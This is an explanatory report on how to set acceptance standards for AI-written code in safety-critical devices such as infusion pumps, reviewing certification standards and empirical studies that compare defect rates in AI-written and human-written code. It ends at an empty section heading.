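Railway engineering has a precedent in GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good"), a principle that requires a new transport system to carry no more risk overall than an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Because the comparison is overall, a new signalling system may be worse in one respect if it is better by at least as much in others.

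GAMAB compares risk, which depends on how often harm occurs and how bad it is. A pump maker using the rule could therefore accept an AI-written module with four display defects over a human-written one with two defects, if one of those two could cause an overdose. The rule also compares whole systems. Suppose the company writes 10,000 lines because AI code is cheap, where its programmers would have written 5,000. At 0.25 defects per 1,000 lines instead of 0.3, the AI code has a lower defect density, but the pump ships with 2.5 defects instead of 1.5.

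The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar position on AI in general. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, it wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but did not state them as an error rate (EASA, 2026).

A standard based on a company's own defect rate is easier to meet for companies whose programmers deliver more defects. A pump maker whose programmers deliver 3 defects per KLOC could accept an AI module with 2, while a better competitor would reject the same module for the same kind of patient. The company also needs to know its own rate, and few companies have counted enough defects in comparable code to estimate it. This gets harder as AI takes over the work, because the company stops collecting new data on its programmers' code.

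The standard can also slip over time. If a company accepts defect rates up to 10% above the baseline and then makes each accepted product the next baseline, the permitted rate can nearly double after seven rounds. Keeping the original human rate as the baseline prevents this.

### The best human practice on record

People have delivered critical software with about 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code. A company that tolerates more in a dose calculation has decided that a better process costs too much, and it should have to justify that decision whether people or AI wrote the code. A fixed limit also holds every company to the same standard, so a team with a poor record isn't allowed more defects.

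There is little evidence that new embedded code can reach 0.1 defects per KLOC, and a strict limit can also leave patients worse off. If the AI's module had 0.15 defects per KLOC, a company with a limit of 0.1 would reject it, and patients would get the programmers' module at 0.3, with twice as many defects. The limit improves safety only if the company applies it to its own programmers too.

### A standard stricter than any human one

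The case for holding AI-written code to a higher standard than human code is that many companies may use the same model and receive the same mistake. Suppose 100 pump makers each need a dose module, and any one module has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous error. If 100 human teams make their errors independently, one maker is affected on average, and there is practically no chance that all of them are. If all 100 makers use the same AI-written module, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all of them are affected and a 99% chance that none are.

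A stricter limit is justified only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones. With pumps they probably would, because a hospital that withdraws one maker's pumps normally switches to another's, which it couldn't do if they all failed together. If that made the harm per pump five times as great, the shared module would need a 0.2% chance of error to match the expected harm of the 100 human-written ones. The multiplier is likely to be smaller, since a model does not write identical code for every customer and human teams also repeat each other's mistakes.

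The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with shared failures without setting a stricter error rate. Under its guidance on airliner system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If a pump relied on two programs to check each other and one model had written both, a similar rule would require the pump's maker to show that the programs don't fail together.

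A superhuman limit is also hard to verify, since data from a single module can't even distinguish 0.1 defects per KLOC from 0.2, and hard to set, since no human record shows what it should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability before anyone tests the system. That would make the value judgement public, but the paper's method measures how often a neural network fails on slightly altered inputs and doesn't yield a limit for defects in code.

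### The same obligations, whoever wrote the code

The remaining option drops the human comparison and requires AI-written code to go through the same analysis, reviews, tests and record-keeping as any other code at its integrity level. *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) makes the best case for it. Innolitics, the consultancy that published it, helps companies get medical software approved. It argues that neither an AI nor a human engineer can produce code that inherently complies with the medical software standard, because compliance depends on the evidence a company assembles about the code. It notes that many people once expected the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to reject software written in two-week cycles, but the agency cleared it because companies supplied the same evidence as before.

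This approach is practical because nobody needs to know which lines an AI wrote. A company would need to know that to apply a separate error rate to AI-written code. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* cites a survey of 785 developers by the security company Black Duck, in which 89% of embedded development teams used AI coding assistants. A quarter of organisations banned them, and developers in most of those organisations reported using them anyway.

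Ladkin (2025) argues in *AI Hallucination Cases* that code from a language model cannot satisfy the main safety standards. Ladkin points to more than 50 documentation requirements in the software part of IEC 61508 and sees no provision in the standards for such code. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also consider AI code unsuitable for certification when developers accept it with little review, because it comes without traceable evidence. Innolitics would agree about the code on its own, so the dispute is over whether a company can add the evidence afterwards.

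Innolitics gives the example of a hypothetical heart-monitoring program that cardiologists have prototyped with an AI. Engineers write down what the program should do, analyse the hazards and add checks around the AI's code that reject bad inputs and outputs outside expected bounds. They then test the program against the written requirements. In a pump, such checks would stop a dose of 500 millilitres an hour if the limit were 100, but they would allow a dose of 12 when the correct one was 8. The engineers also risk writing requirements that only describe what the AI's code already does, in which case its mistakes would pass the tests.

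A deeper weakness is that engineers developed today's obligations through experience with human errors. The same reviews and tests could leave 0.3 defects per thousand lines of code in programmers' work and 1 in an AI's, even though both modules met every obligation.

### How the main safety standards accept code

The main safety standards already accept code based on its development process and supporting evidence. The software's integrity level determines which activities developers must carry out and how thoroughly.

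| Standard | Field | Ranks, lowest to highest | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aviation | Level E to A | Evidence for up to 71 objectives at level A, with independent checks on 30 of them |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | SIL 1 to 4 | Design, coding and testing by techniques suited to the SIL, with documents for each step |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to D | Safety requirements traced through design, code and tests, using methods suited to the ASIL |
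| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A to C | Records of planning, requirements, design, testing, risk management and problem resolution |

None of the four sets a limit on defects per KLOC. A dose module with a true rate of 0.05 would fail if the team couldn't link its code to requirements and tests, while one with a rate of 0.5 could pass if the team had done the required work and dealt with every problem it found, because nobody would know about the remaining defects.

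*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* distinguishes standards that prescribe methods from those that set objectives and let developers choose how to meet them. DO-178C mostly sets objectives, while IEC 61508 recommends particular techniques for each safety integrity level. An objective such as "the code meets its requirements" can apply to any author, but a recommended technique may assume a programmer who follows it while writing the code.

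### Where numerical failure targets apply

Safety engineering uses numerical targets, but they apply to failures of a whole function or its hardware. The FAA sets the targets for airliners according to how severely a failure would affect the aircraft.

| Effect of the failure | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | About 1 in 100,000 |
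| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These failure-rate calculations don't cover mistakes in requirements, design and code. The FAA distinguishes errors from failures and addresses errors through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct them, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, says this is because engineers can calculate how often a system fails from the known failure rates of its components, but have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Levy and Perl are right that a flight-control function has a target of one failure in a billion hours, but its software has not necessarily been measured to that level.

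The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of mistakes by flight crews and maintenance staff. Instead, it asks manufacturers to show that the people involved will notice a problem and can deal with it. This is a precedent against basing a safety decision on a human error rate alone.

The other standards also treat software failures differently from random hardware failures. IEC 61508 allows between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours for a SIL 4 function in continuous use. Engineers calculate how much random hardware failures contribute to that rate and rely on prescribed techniques for the software. The standard also lets developers argue from a long record of failure-free use, but new code has no such record. For the most critical vehicle functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. IEC 62304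 sets no failure rate for software. When assigning the software's safety class, developers assume that it will fail.

### What regulators and standards bodies said in 2025 and 2026

The most direct statement on AI-written code comes from MISRA, a consortium whose rules for C are standard in embedded software. Their 2025 edition treats AI-generated code the same as handwritten code, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, an announcement from a tool vendor. AI-written code therefore doesn't get the concessions that MISRA makes for conventional code generators.

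With those generators, engineers draw a model of the control system that they can run as a simulation, and the generator translates the model into source code (MISRA, 2025). ISO 26262 then requires engineers to run the same test cases on the model and the code and compare the results. Engineers can't run a prompt written in English, so they have no such reference for checking an AI's code. According to Parasoft, the vendor behind the announcement, MISRA's reason was that AI code lacks the deterministic guarantees of model-based generators.

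EASA's conference paper suggests a general rule for AI tools. A tool may need no qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. For code, much depends on what counts as full verification, since the FAA acknowledges that exhaustively testing complex systems can be impossible or impractical.

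ISO 26262 requires a similar assessment of any software tool. Developers decide whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and then how confident they are that another step would catch it. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, make this assessment for an AI tool at Nvidia that reviews software requirements but can't edit them. They conclude that it could mask errors but that other checks would very probably catch them, so the tool falls in the lowest category, which requires no qualification. They want AI to be used for reviewing work before it is used for creating any. An AI that writes code could introduce errors, so its category would depend on how many of them later checks catch.

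Most of the other recent documents concern AI that runs inside the product:

- EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper in June that extends its guidance to more AI techniques and to operations with little or no human involvement.
- EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 cover machine-learning systems, with generative AI to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.
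- An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 asks how to evaluate devices that contain generative AI, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports.

These documents would matter if a language model adjusted a pump's dose at the bedside. But if the pump runs fixed C code that an AI wrote a year earlier, that code behaves like any other conventional program.

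More specific guidance on tools is coming. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), published by a consultancy, says that the FAA has no dedicated rule or advisory circular for AI-assisted aircraft design, and that the results must meet existing safety requirements. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also says to "Treat AI as a tool, not a human", so that responsibility stays with identifiable people. Error rates can still be compared under this principle, but a good rate can't replace an accountable engineer.

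### Decisions that no requirement asked for

Code has to do something in every situation, including those the specification leaves out. Suppose the pump's specification covers how to use the flow sensor's reading but not what to do if the sensor stops responding. Whoever writes the module might make it keep using the last reading for 30 seconds, or make it stop the pump and sound an alarm. Either choice creates a derived requirement, one that comes from a design or coding decision and not from a higher-level requirement.

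Under DO-178C, developers must pass derived requirements to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, because these requirements can invalidate the hazard analysis. For example, using an old reading for thirty seconds may be harmless with saline but dangerous with a drug that acts in seconds, and a programmer can't tell which from the code alone.

Comparing defect rates doesn't reveal the problem because testers judge behaviour against the specification. If the specification doesn't mention a dead sensor, no test covers one, and nobody records a defect. In an invented example, a human-written and an AI-written module each have 2.5 known defects and 40 derived requirements, of which one in 50 is dangerous. The programmers submit 36 of theirs to the safety engineers, who correct any dangerous ones. The remaining four include 0.08 dangerous requirements on average. If nobody reviews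 the AI's 40, they include 0.8, ten times as many, although the defect counts are identical.

Jama Software, which sells software for managing requirements, argues that AI makes dozens of these decisions whenever it implements a feature and records none of them. It offers no measurements to support this, and human programmers also leave decisions unrecorded. A team can check by having reviewers list, for both modules, the decisions that no requirement covers.

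Testing under DO-178C can expose some of the behavior that no requirement calls for. Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If no test reached a 30-second timeout, for example, someone has to explain why it is there. But if the AI also writes the tests by looking at its own code, they will exercise the timeout, and the measurement won't reveal that it has no matching requirement.

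Written requirements can also be wrong, and a defect count doesn't show that either. Levy and Perl note that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Yet 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which the software did what its requirements specified and repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

### Using the obligations and a comparison together

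For the dose module, the medical standard's obligations have to come first, because a defect rate can't show that someone has examined the dead-sensor decision. Meeting those obligations doesn't show whether the AI leaves more defects than the programmers did, so the company also needs to compare the AI with the team it would replace. A maximum defect rate for both, such as the 1 defect per KLOC at the upper end of good human practice, would keep a company with a poor record from using that record to justify poor AI-written code.

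On these terms, the AI's module still fails, at 0.5 against 0.3. The company could meet the standard by adding a review that finds at least 40% of the remaining defects in the AI's code, reducing the expected number from 2.5 to 1.5 or fewer.

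## Measuring AI-written code against human-written code

Published research can't supply a pair of figures like those in the pump example, where the company knew that its programmers delivered 0.3 defects per KLOC and the AI 0.5. Researchers have compared AI-written and human-written code many times, but they have counted different things, and their results range from fewer problems in the AI's code to about twice as many.

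Most of these comparisons use one of three designs. In paired generation, researchers give an AI model the description of a function that a person wrote and ask for a new version. The person and the model get the same task, so easier work can't explain a better result. But nobody edits, reviews or tests the model's version, so the comparison provides little evidence about the code that would reach users.

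Other researchers compare pull requests from real projects, some written with AI and some without. These pull requests contain code that somebody meant to use, in its full context. However, developers choose which tasks to give an AI, and researchers often have to guess which code was written with one.

Before-and-after studies follow a firm's developers as they adopt AI tools. The better ones also follow colleagues who haven't adopted the tools and subtract the change in those colleagues' results over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. This comes closest to estimating what a manager wants to know, which is how adopting AI will affect the firm's defects. The estimate includes the effects of every other change that comes with adoption, such as lighter review, so it isn't an error rate for the AI itself.

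### Functions written twice

The largest paired comparison, by Improta and colleagues, covers 787,562 functions from about 34,000 open-source repositories. They asked AI models to write each function from its signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring (the programmer's short description of it). The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). All are well behind the leading models of 2026. The researchers then ran static-analysis tools on the human and AI versions, and used a separate tool, Semgrep, to look for security problems.

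| Language | Author | Functions with a non-security finding | Functions with a security finding | Missing or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 55.5% | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| | OpenAI | 38.7% | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| | DeepSeek | 61.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| | Qwen | 62.5% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Java | Human | 34.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| | OpenAI | 35.3% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| | DeepSeek | 69.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% |
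| | Qwen | 27.2% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| C | Human | 45.9% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| | OpenAI | 42.4% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| | DeepSeek | 49.3% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| | Qwen | 46.0% | 6.7% | 16.1% |

The tools flagged more than half of the human-written Python functions, even though these came from popular projects that people were using. The share of functions flagged can therefore help to compare authors, but it isn't a failure rate.

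Two rules out of 350 are enough to change whether human or AI-written code looks better. In Python, human code had 429,247 non-security findings, while code from the three models averaged about 360,000, or 16% fewer. But 202,259 of the human findings came from a single rule against using parts of a program marked as internal, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. Without that rule, the models' code has about 40% more findings than human code. Excluding the rule against unused parameters as well leaves both with about 200,000, though an unused parameter can be a real mistake.

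The models also differed more from each other than from people. In Java, Qwen had non-security findings in 27% of its functions and DeepSeek in 70%, and the rate for human-written code fell between the two. A pump company can't use an average for "AI-written code" when the rate depends this much on which model it chooses.

The security results are less favourable to the AI in Python and Java, where every model wrote more functions with security findings than people did and had more high-severity findings in total. In Java, the number of findings Semgrep rated high-severity ranged from 1.6 times the human total for Qwen to 10.9 times for DeepSeek.

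The result reversed in C, the language that matters most for embedded software. Human code had 13,565 high-severity findings, mostly patterns that can make a program write outside its block of memory. DeepSeek's code had 11,491, Qwen's had 6,580 and gpt-oss's had 5,941.

Much of this advantage comes from writing less code. The human C functions averaged 26 lines and the AI ones 11. Adjusted for each author's average function length, the human code had about 1.8 high-severity findings per thousand lines, gpt-oss 1.5, Qwen 1.9 and DeepSeek 5.8. If the short functions did everything they were supposed to, findings per function is the right measure and the AI code is safer. But Improta and colleagues think the models probably left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They had no tests for most of the functions, so they couldn't check whether any version matched its description.

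The human functions had already been through whatever editing and review their projects did, while the AI wrote first drafts without seeing the surrounding program, which makes the AI look worse. But the models had probably seen many of the original functions during training, and copying from them would make the AI's code look more like the human code than it would on a new task.

### A newer model on difficult tasks

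Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. They chose these tasks because at least two of the older models had each written code for them with three or more findings, and those models had at least one type of problem in common. They ran the human-written versions of the same functions through the same tools.

| Language | Non-security finding, human | Non-security finding, Claude | Security finding, human | Security finding, Claude | High-severity, human | High-severity, Claude |
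|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Excluding security findings, Claude's code had 933 findings and the human code had 947. Claude's code was 99% as long as the human code in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so whether findings are counted per function or per line matters much less than it did for the older models.

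The selected tasks were ones on which other AI models had done badly, which probably made the comparison harder for Claude. The equal totals are therefore decent evidence that a 2026 model triggers no more of these warnings than people do. In Python, 15 of Claude's 200 functions had a high-severity security finding, compared with three of the human ones. The selection may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. It also means that none of these rates applies to ordinary work.

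### Code from real projects

The most widely quoted comparison of pull requests is CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025). The company examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. It found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI pull requests, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 in the human ones.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, counted the issues using its own classification and ends the report by recommending its product. The count may still be right, but it includes everything from formatting to logic errors. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI pull requests, and formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. Logic and correctness problems, which matter more in a pump, were 75% more common. CodeRabbit also reports that pull requests with unusually many issues were much more common in the AI group,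 so the gap between typical pull requests may be smaller than the gap between the averages.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares likely AI-generated code with matched human code and finds them similar in structure. This seems to contradict the paired study, where the AI-written functions were half the usual length. The results may differ because people had chosen the repository code and fitted it into a working program, while the functions in the paired study came straight from the model. Changes involving AI also needed more follow-up modification, possibly because they had more defects or because developers were using AI on parts of the program that were still changing.

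Even a very large count is hard to interpret without a human comparison. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu (2026) ran static analysis before and after each of 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved changes to a program) to find the issues each one added. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the issues were still present in the latest version. Running the same analysis on commits by people working on the same projects would show whether these rates are better or worse than the human rates.

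Confirmed vulnerabilities are rarer than scanner warnings. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a research team's summary of its own journal article, covers 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# code that developers got from GPT models in real conversations. The team ran several scanners on the snippets and checked the warnings by hand. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 snippets, about 2% of the sample, and concluded that the AI's code was about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' code. The 2% figure is probably too low, because many snippets were incomplete and the scanners can't have flagged every weakness.

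### Before-and-after studies inside firms

The study closest to safety-critical work is *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a large Chinese car manufacturer's internal development logs to compare defects before and after the company adopted an AI coding assistant. The study found no statistically significant reduction in defect density, and the defects were more severe after adoption.

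Defect density rose when developers asked the assistant questions in a chat and fell when they let it complete code as they typed. Severity rose in both cases. A company that read only the overall average might conclude that the tool had no effect on the number of defects, when the effect depended on how developers used it.

Defects can be more severe on average even when the number of serious ones hasn't risen. Suppose a team would normally introduce ten defects in a module, two of them serious, and code completion prevents four of the minor ones. The share of serious defects rises from 20% to 33%, but their number is still two. This could explain the result for code completion, but not the one for chat, where defects were both more numerous and more severe. For a pump maker, the number of serious defects is the figure to look for, and it could rise even if the total stayed the same.

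The other detailed study has more data but weaker measures of quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly over the period, and it didn't rise when individual developers took up AI.

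This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues read it, but it doesn't show that the number of mistakes stayed the same. They estimate that at the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer's reverts had grown to 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests to 1.8 times. A developer who used to submit 100 pull requests, five of them reverts, would now submit 180, seven of them reverts. The share of reverts falls from 5% to 3.9%, but the company is undoing 40% more changes per developer.

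Bug fixes grew faster still, to 2.6 times the earlier number per developer. Some may have repaired old defects that people previously had no time for, and others may have repaired new ones. He and colleagues could not distinguish the two without records from the company's issue tracker. They found no sign that developers tended to open bug fixes in the 14 days after merging an AI-authored pull request. However, two weeks is a short time, since Paina and colleagues expected most of the bug fixes in their open-source projects to come after the first 18 months.

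Human review also fell during the study, from 89% of pull requests to 68%, as automated review expanded. The flat revert rate was therefore measured while the way code was checked was changing, and a team that looks at its code less may also notice fewer reasons to revert a change. An online service can revert a bad change the same afternoon, whereas a pump maker may have to recall devices from hospitals.

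### Embedded code and the MISRA rules

Studies of AI-written embedded code have mostly measured how well it follows the MISRA rules for C and C++. These rules ban or discourage constructs that often lead to errors, and developers can justify exceptions to many of them. A violation found by static analysis is therefore not necessarily a defect.

Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, asked six AI systems to write each of two short C programs three times, in full compliance with MISRA C:2012. One program calculates a checksum, a number used to detect whether data has changed in transit. The other encodes a message so that it contains no zero bytes, which requires more careful handling of memory. The checksum programs averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations, depending on the system, and the encoding programs had more.

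| System | Average violations per encoding program | Programs that passed their test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Claude's code followed the rules best but worked least often. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and DeepSeek's failure was in the test code. Still, two of Claude's programs put extra zeros in a message, which makes them wrong however few rules they break. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote an unrequested decoder, so they had more code in which to break rules.

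A total also gives trivial and dangerous violations equal weight. About half of the violations in the encoding programs, 68 of 132, were of an advisory rule that a function should have only one exit. Three were of a rule against calculating memory addresses that may be invalid, an error that could crash a device or corrupt its data.

An earlier study, Umer's *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), found much higher rates in C++. Five chat models each wrote a few checksum functions, and their programs had 13 to 67 violations in 52 to 69 lines. The worst program averaged more than one violation per line. DeepSeek's had the fewest violations but didn't compile. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 came from a single line of test data, which the checker flagged repeatedly for the way it stored a list of numbers.

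Neither Öztop nor Umer asked people to write the same programs, so we can't tell from their results whether AI breaks the rules more often than embedded programmers do in a first draft. Professionals also run a checker and fix what it finds before they submit code. When Umer pointed out one violation to ChatGPT and asked it to correct the code, it fixed the problem. A fair test would let both the AI and the programmers use the checker, then compare the remaining violations and whether the programs worked. Researchers would also need to record exactly which models they used. Öztop's report lists Gemini 3 Pro in its methods but Gemini 2.0 Flash in its references.

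### Why the results conflict

| Study | What it measured | Result for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues, older models | Functions with non-security findings | From 30% fewer to twice as many, by model and language |
| Improta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Non-security findings on 600 difficult tasks | 933, against 947 for people |
| CodeRabbit | Issues per pull request | 10.83, against 6.45 |
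| *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* | Vulnerabilities confirmed by hand | About as likely as in developers' code |
| Zhang and colleagues | Defects in a firm's logs | No significant fall in density, higher severity |
| He and colleagues | Share of pull requests that are reverts | No rise |

These results measure different things, so they are less contradictory than they look. A pull request can have ten naming and layout issues, yet be merged and never reverted. That change would count against AI in CodeRabbit's figures and in its favour in a study of reverts.

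The choice of unit can reverse a result even within one dataset. In Java, GPT-3.5 Turbo had fewer non-security findings per function than people (0.73 against 0.91) but more per KLOC (about 81 against 65), because its functions were shorter. Pull requests also vary in size, and CodeRabbit didn't adjust for this. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests changed about 56% more lines than others. If that was also true of CodeRabbit's sample, the AI had only about 8% more issues per line, compared with 68% more per pull request. But the study of real-world repositories found that AI-involved commits were smaller than human ones. If CodeRabbit's AI pull requests were also smaller, adjusting for size would widen the gap.

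Some of the improvement from the older generators to Claude Opus 4.8 seems to come from using a newer model, though the tasks were also different. But newer models aren't better on every measure. When Improta and colleagues gave 1,000 of the same Python descriptions to both OpenAI models, code from the newer gpt-oss-20B triggered more general findings than code from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but fewer of its functions had security findings.

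The choice of tasks can change the measured vulnerability rate far more than the choice of model. In an experiment cited in *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, researchers built 89 programming tasks around the most dangerous known weaknesses, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for them were vulnerable. For code from real conversations, the confirmed rate was 2%. The 40% figure is a fair measure of how Copilot behaves when a task invites a security mistake, but it would greatly overestimate the rate for everyday code.

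Uncertain authorship affects every comparison of code in public repositories. CodeRabbit assumed that people had written any pull request without signs of AI. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, show how risky that assumption is. They combined several kinds of evidence and found 850,157 commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Searching for the tool's own account, the method most adoption studies rely on, found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

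Hidden AI code in the human group makes the two groups look more alike. If a third of CodeRabbit's human pull requests were really AI-written and averaged 10.83 issues, like the known AI ones, the true human average would be about 4.3 issues, and AI-written pull requests would have 2.5 times as many. How a study detects AI code also affects which work it includes. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents detected through pull requests appeared to do mostly new features, while those detected through commits appeared to do maintenance. A researcher could therefore mistake a difference between kinds of work for a difference between AI and human authors.

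### Current models and safety-critical code

The evidence on recent models comes mainly from warnings measured on the 600 tasks given to Claude Opus 4.8 and reverts measured up to April 2026 at the business software company, where people and AI worked together. None of these comparisons includes a model released after May 2026, and none gives confirmed defect rates for both a current model and people who did the same job under the same checks.

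There is also little data on how often current models make mistakes before anyone checks their code. *Between the Commits* (2026) counts errors that Claude corrected before committing code, using transcripts of its work on a program written entirely by AI. Four of roughly 105 pieces of work, or 3.8%, had an error in the code itself, and another eight had an error in a newly written test. With so few cases, the true rate for code errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and the count excludes mistakes that Claude didn't notice.

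*Between the Commits* reports no comparable human baseline, because companies usually start counting defects after a commit. The logs from Humphrey's Personal Software Process are an exception, but they give a rate of about 100 defects per thousand lines of code, which can't be compared with a figure of 3.8% of pieces of work. A direct comparison would require recording people and an AI in the same way on the same tasks.

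There is even less evidence for safety-critical code. The MISRA studies cover short textbook programs and include no human-written code. The car manufacturer's logs record real defects, but they cover developers using an assistant, and the software may not be safety-critical, since a carmaker's software ranges from brake control to office systems. No study here compares delivered defects or failures in use between AI-written and human-written modules built to the same safety requirements. The pump company would therefore have to measure the 0.5 and 0.3 figures for its own code.

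## How the kinds of error differ

Even if the pump company measured both figures, two modules with the same number of defects could differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose its programmers and an AI each write a dose module with ten defects. Two of the programmers' defects and eight of the AI's make the program calculate a wrong dose, and the rest make it crash. If a separate circuit stops the motor and sounds an alarm whenever the program crashes, a crash only interrupts the treatment, while a wrong dose goes into the patient. The AI's module then has four times as many dangerous defects.

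The kind of error also determines which checks can find it. A compiler catches every missing bracket, but it can't catch a misread requirement.

### Sorting defects by the correction they need

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme that IBM developed for comparing mixes of defects. The programmer who fixes a defect assigns it to one of eight types according to the change that fixed it, and notes whether something was missing or incorrect. The types are meant not to overlap, hence "orthogonal". Classifying defects by their fix is more reliable than asking what caused them, because programmers know what they have just changed but can only guess at the cause.

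| Type | What the correction changes | Invented example from a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, through a formal design change | The pump can't deliver two drugs in sequence |
| Interface | How one component communicates with another | One module sends millilitres and the next expects microlitres |
| Algorithm | A calculation or local data structure, with no design change | The formula for average flow is wrong |
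| Assignment | A few lines that set values | The dose total starts at the previous patient's figure |
| Checking | Validation of data before use | The program accepts a negative weight |
| Timing/serialization | Management of shared or real-time resources | Two tasks change the flow rate at once |
| Build/package/merge | Libraries, versions and change management | The product ships with last year's drug list |
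| Documentation | Manuals and maintenance notes | The manual gives the wrong alarm code |

IBM used the mix of defect types to find weak points in its process. In one component, the number of defects almost doubled during the last period of development, and function defects grew to nearly half of the total. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that the team needed to re-examine the design instead of testing more intensively. A pump company could likewise use the mix of defect types in its AI's code to decide which checks to strengthen.

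### Human and AI profiles

Improta and colleagues applied six of the eight types to their paired functions, leaving out documentation and build defects. They assigned each static-analysis rule to a type and counted the warnings in each type. Nobody corrected the code, so the counts are of warnings rather than confirmed defects.

In Python, over 56% of the findings in human code were interface findings, mostly because of the rule against using a program's internal parts. Assignment findings dominated the AI code, where unused parameters were the most common problem. In Java, nearly half of the human findings concerned algorithms, such as functions with too many branches, while almost two thirds of DeepSeek's were function or checking findings. The mix of findings was more alike in C, where one rule about parameters that a caller could easily swap produced most of the interface findings for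 people, gpt-oss and Qwen.

Unused parameters were a larger share of the findings for every AI model than for people.

| Author | Share of Python findings | Share of C findings |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6% | 8% |
| OpenAI model | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen | 37% | 22% |

The experiment may explain some of this difference. The original programmers chose parameters to suit their code, whereas the models had to work from a fixed list and a short description that might not explain every parameter. The classification also hides the pattern, because Improta and colleagues put unused parameters under assignment in Python and under function in C. The individual warnings are therefore more informative than the types.

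The newer Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't show the same skew, and its mix of defect types on the 600 difficult tasks closely matched the human one. Its security findings still differed, with 26 possible command injections in Python against 8 in the human code. A command injection lets outside text run as an instruction to the operating system, which could matter on a hospital server that manages pumps.

### Misread requirements and missing cases

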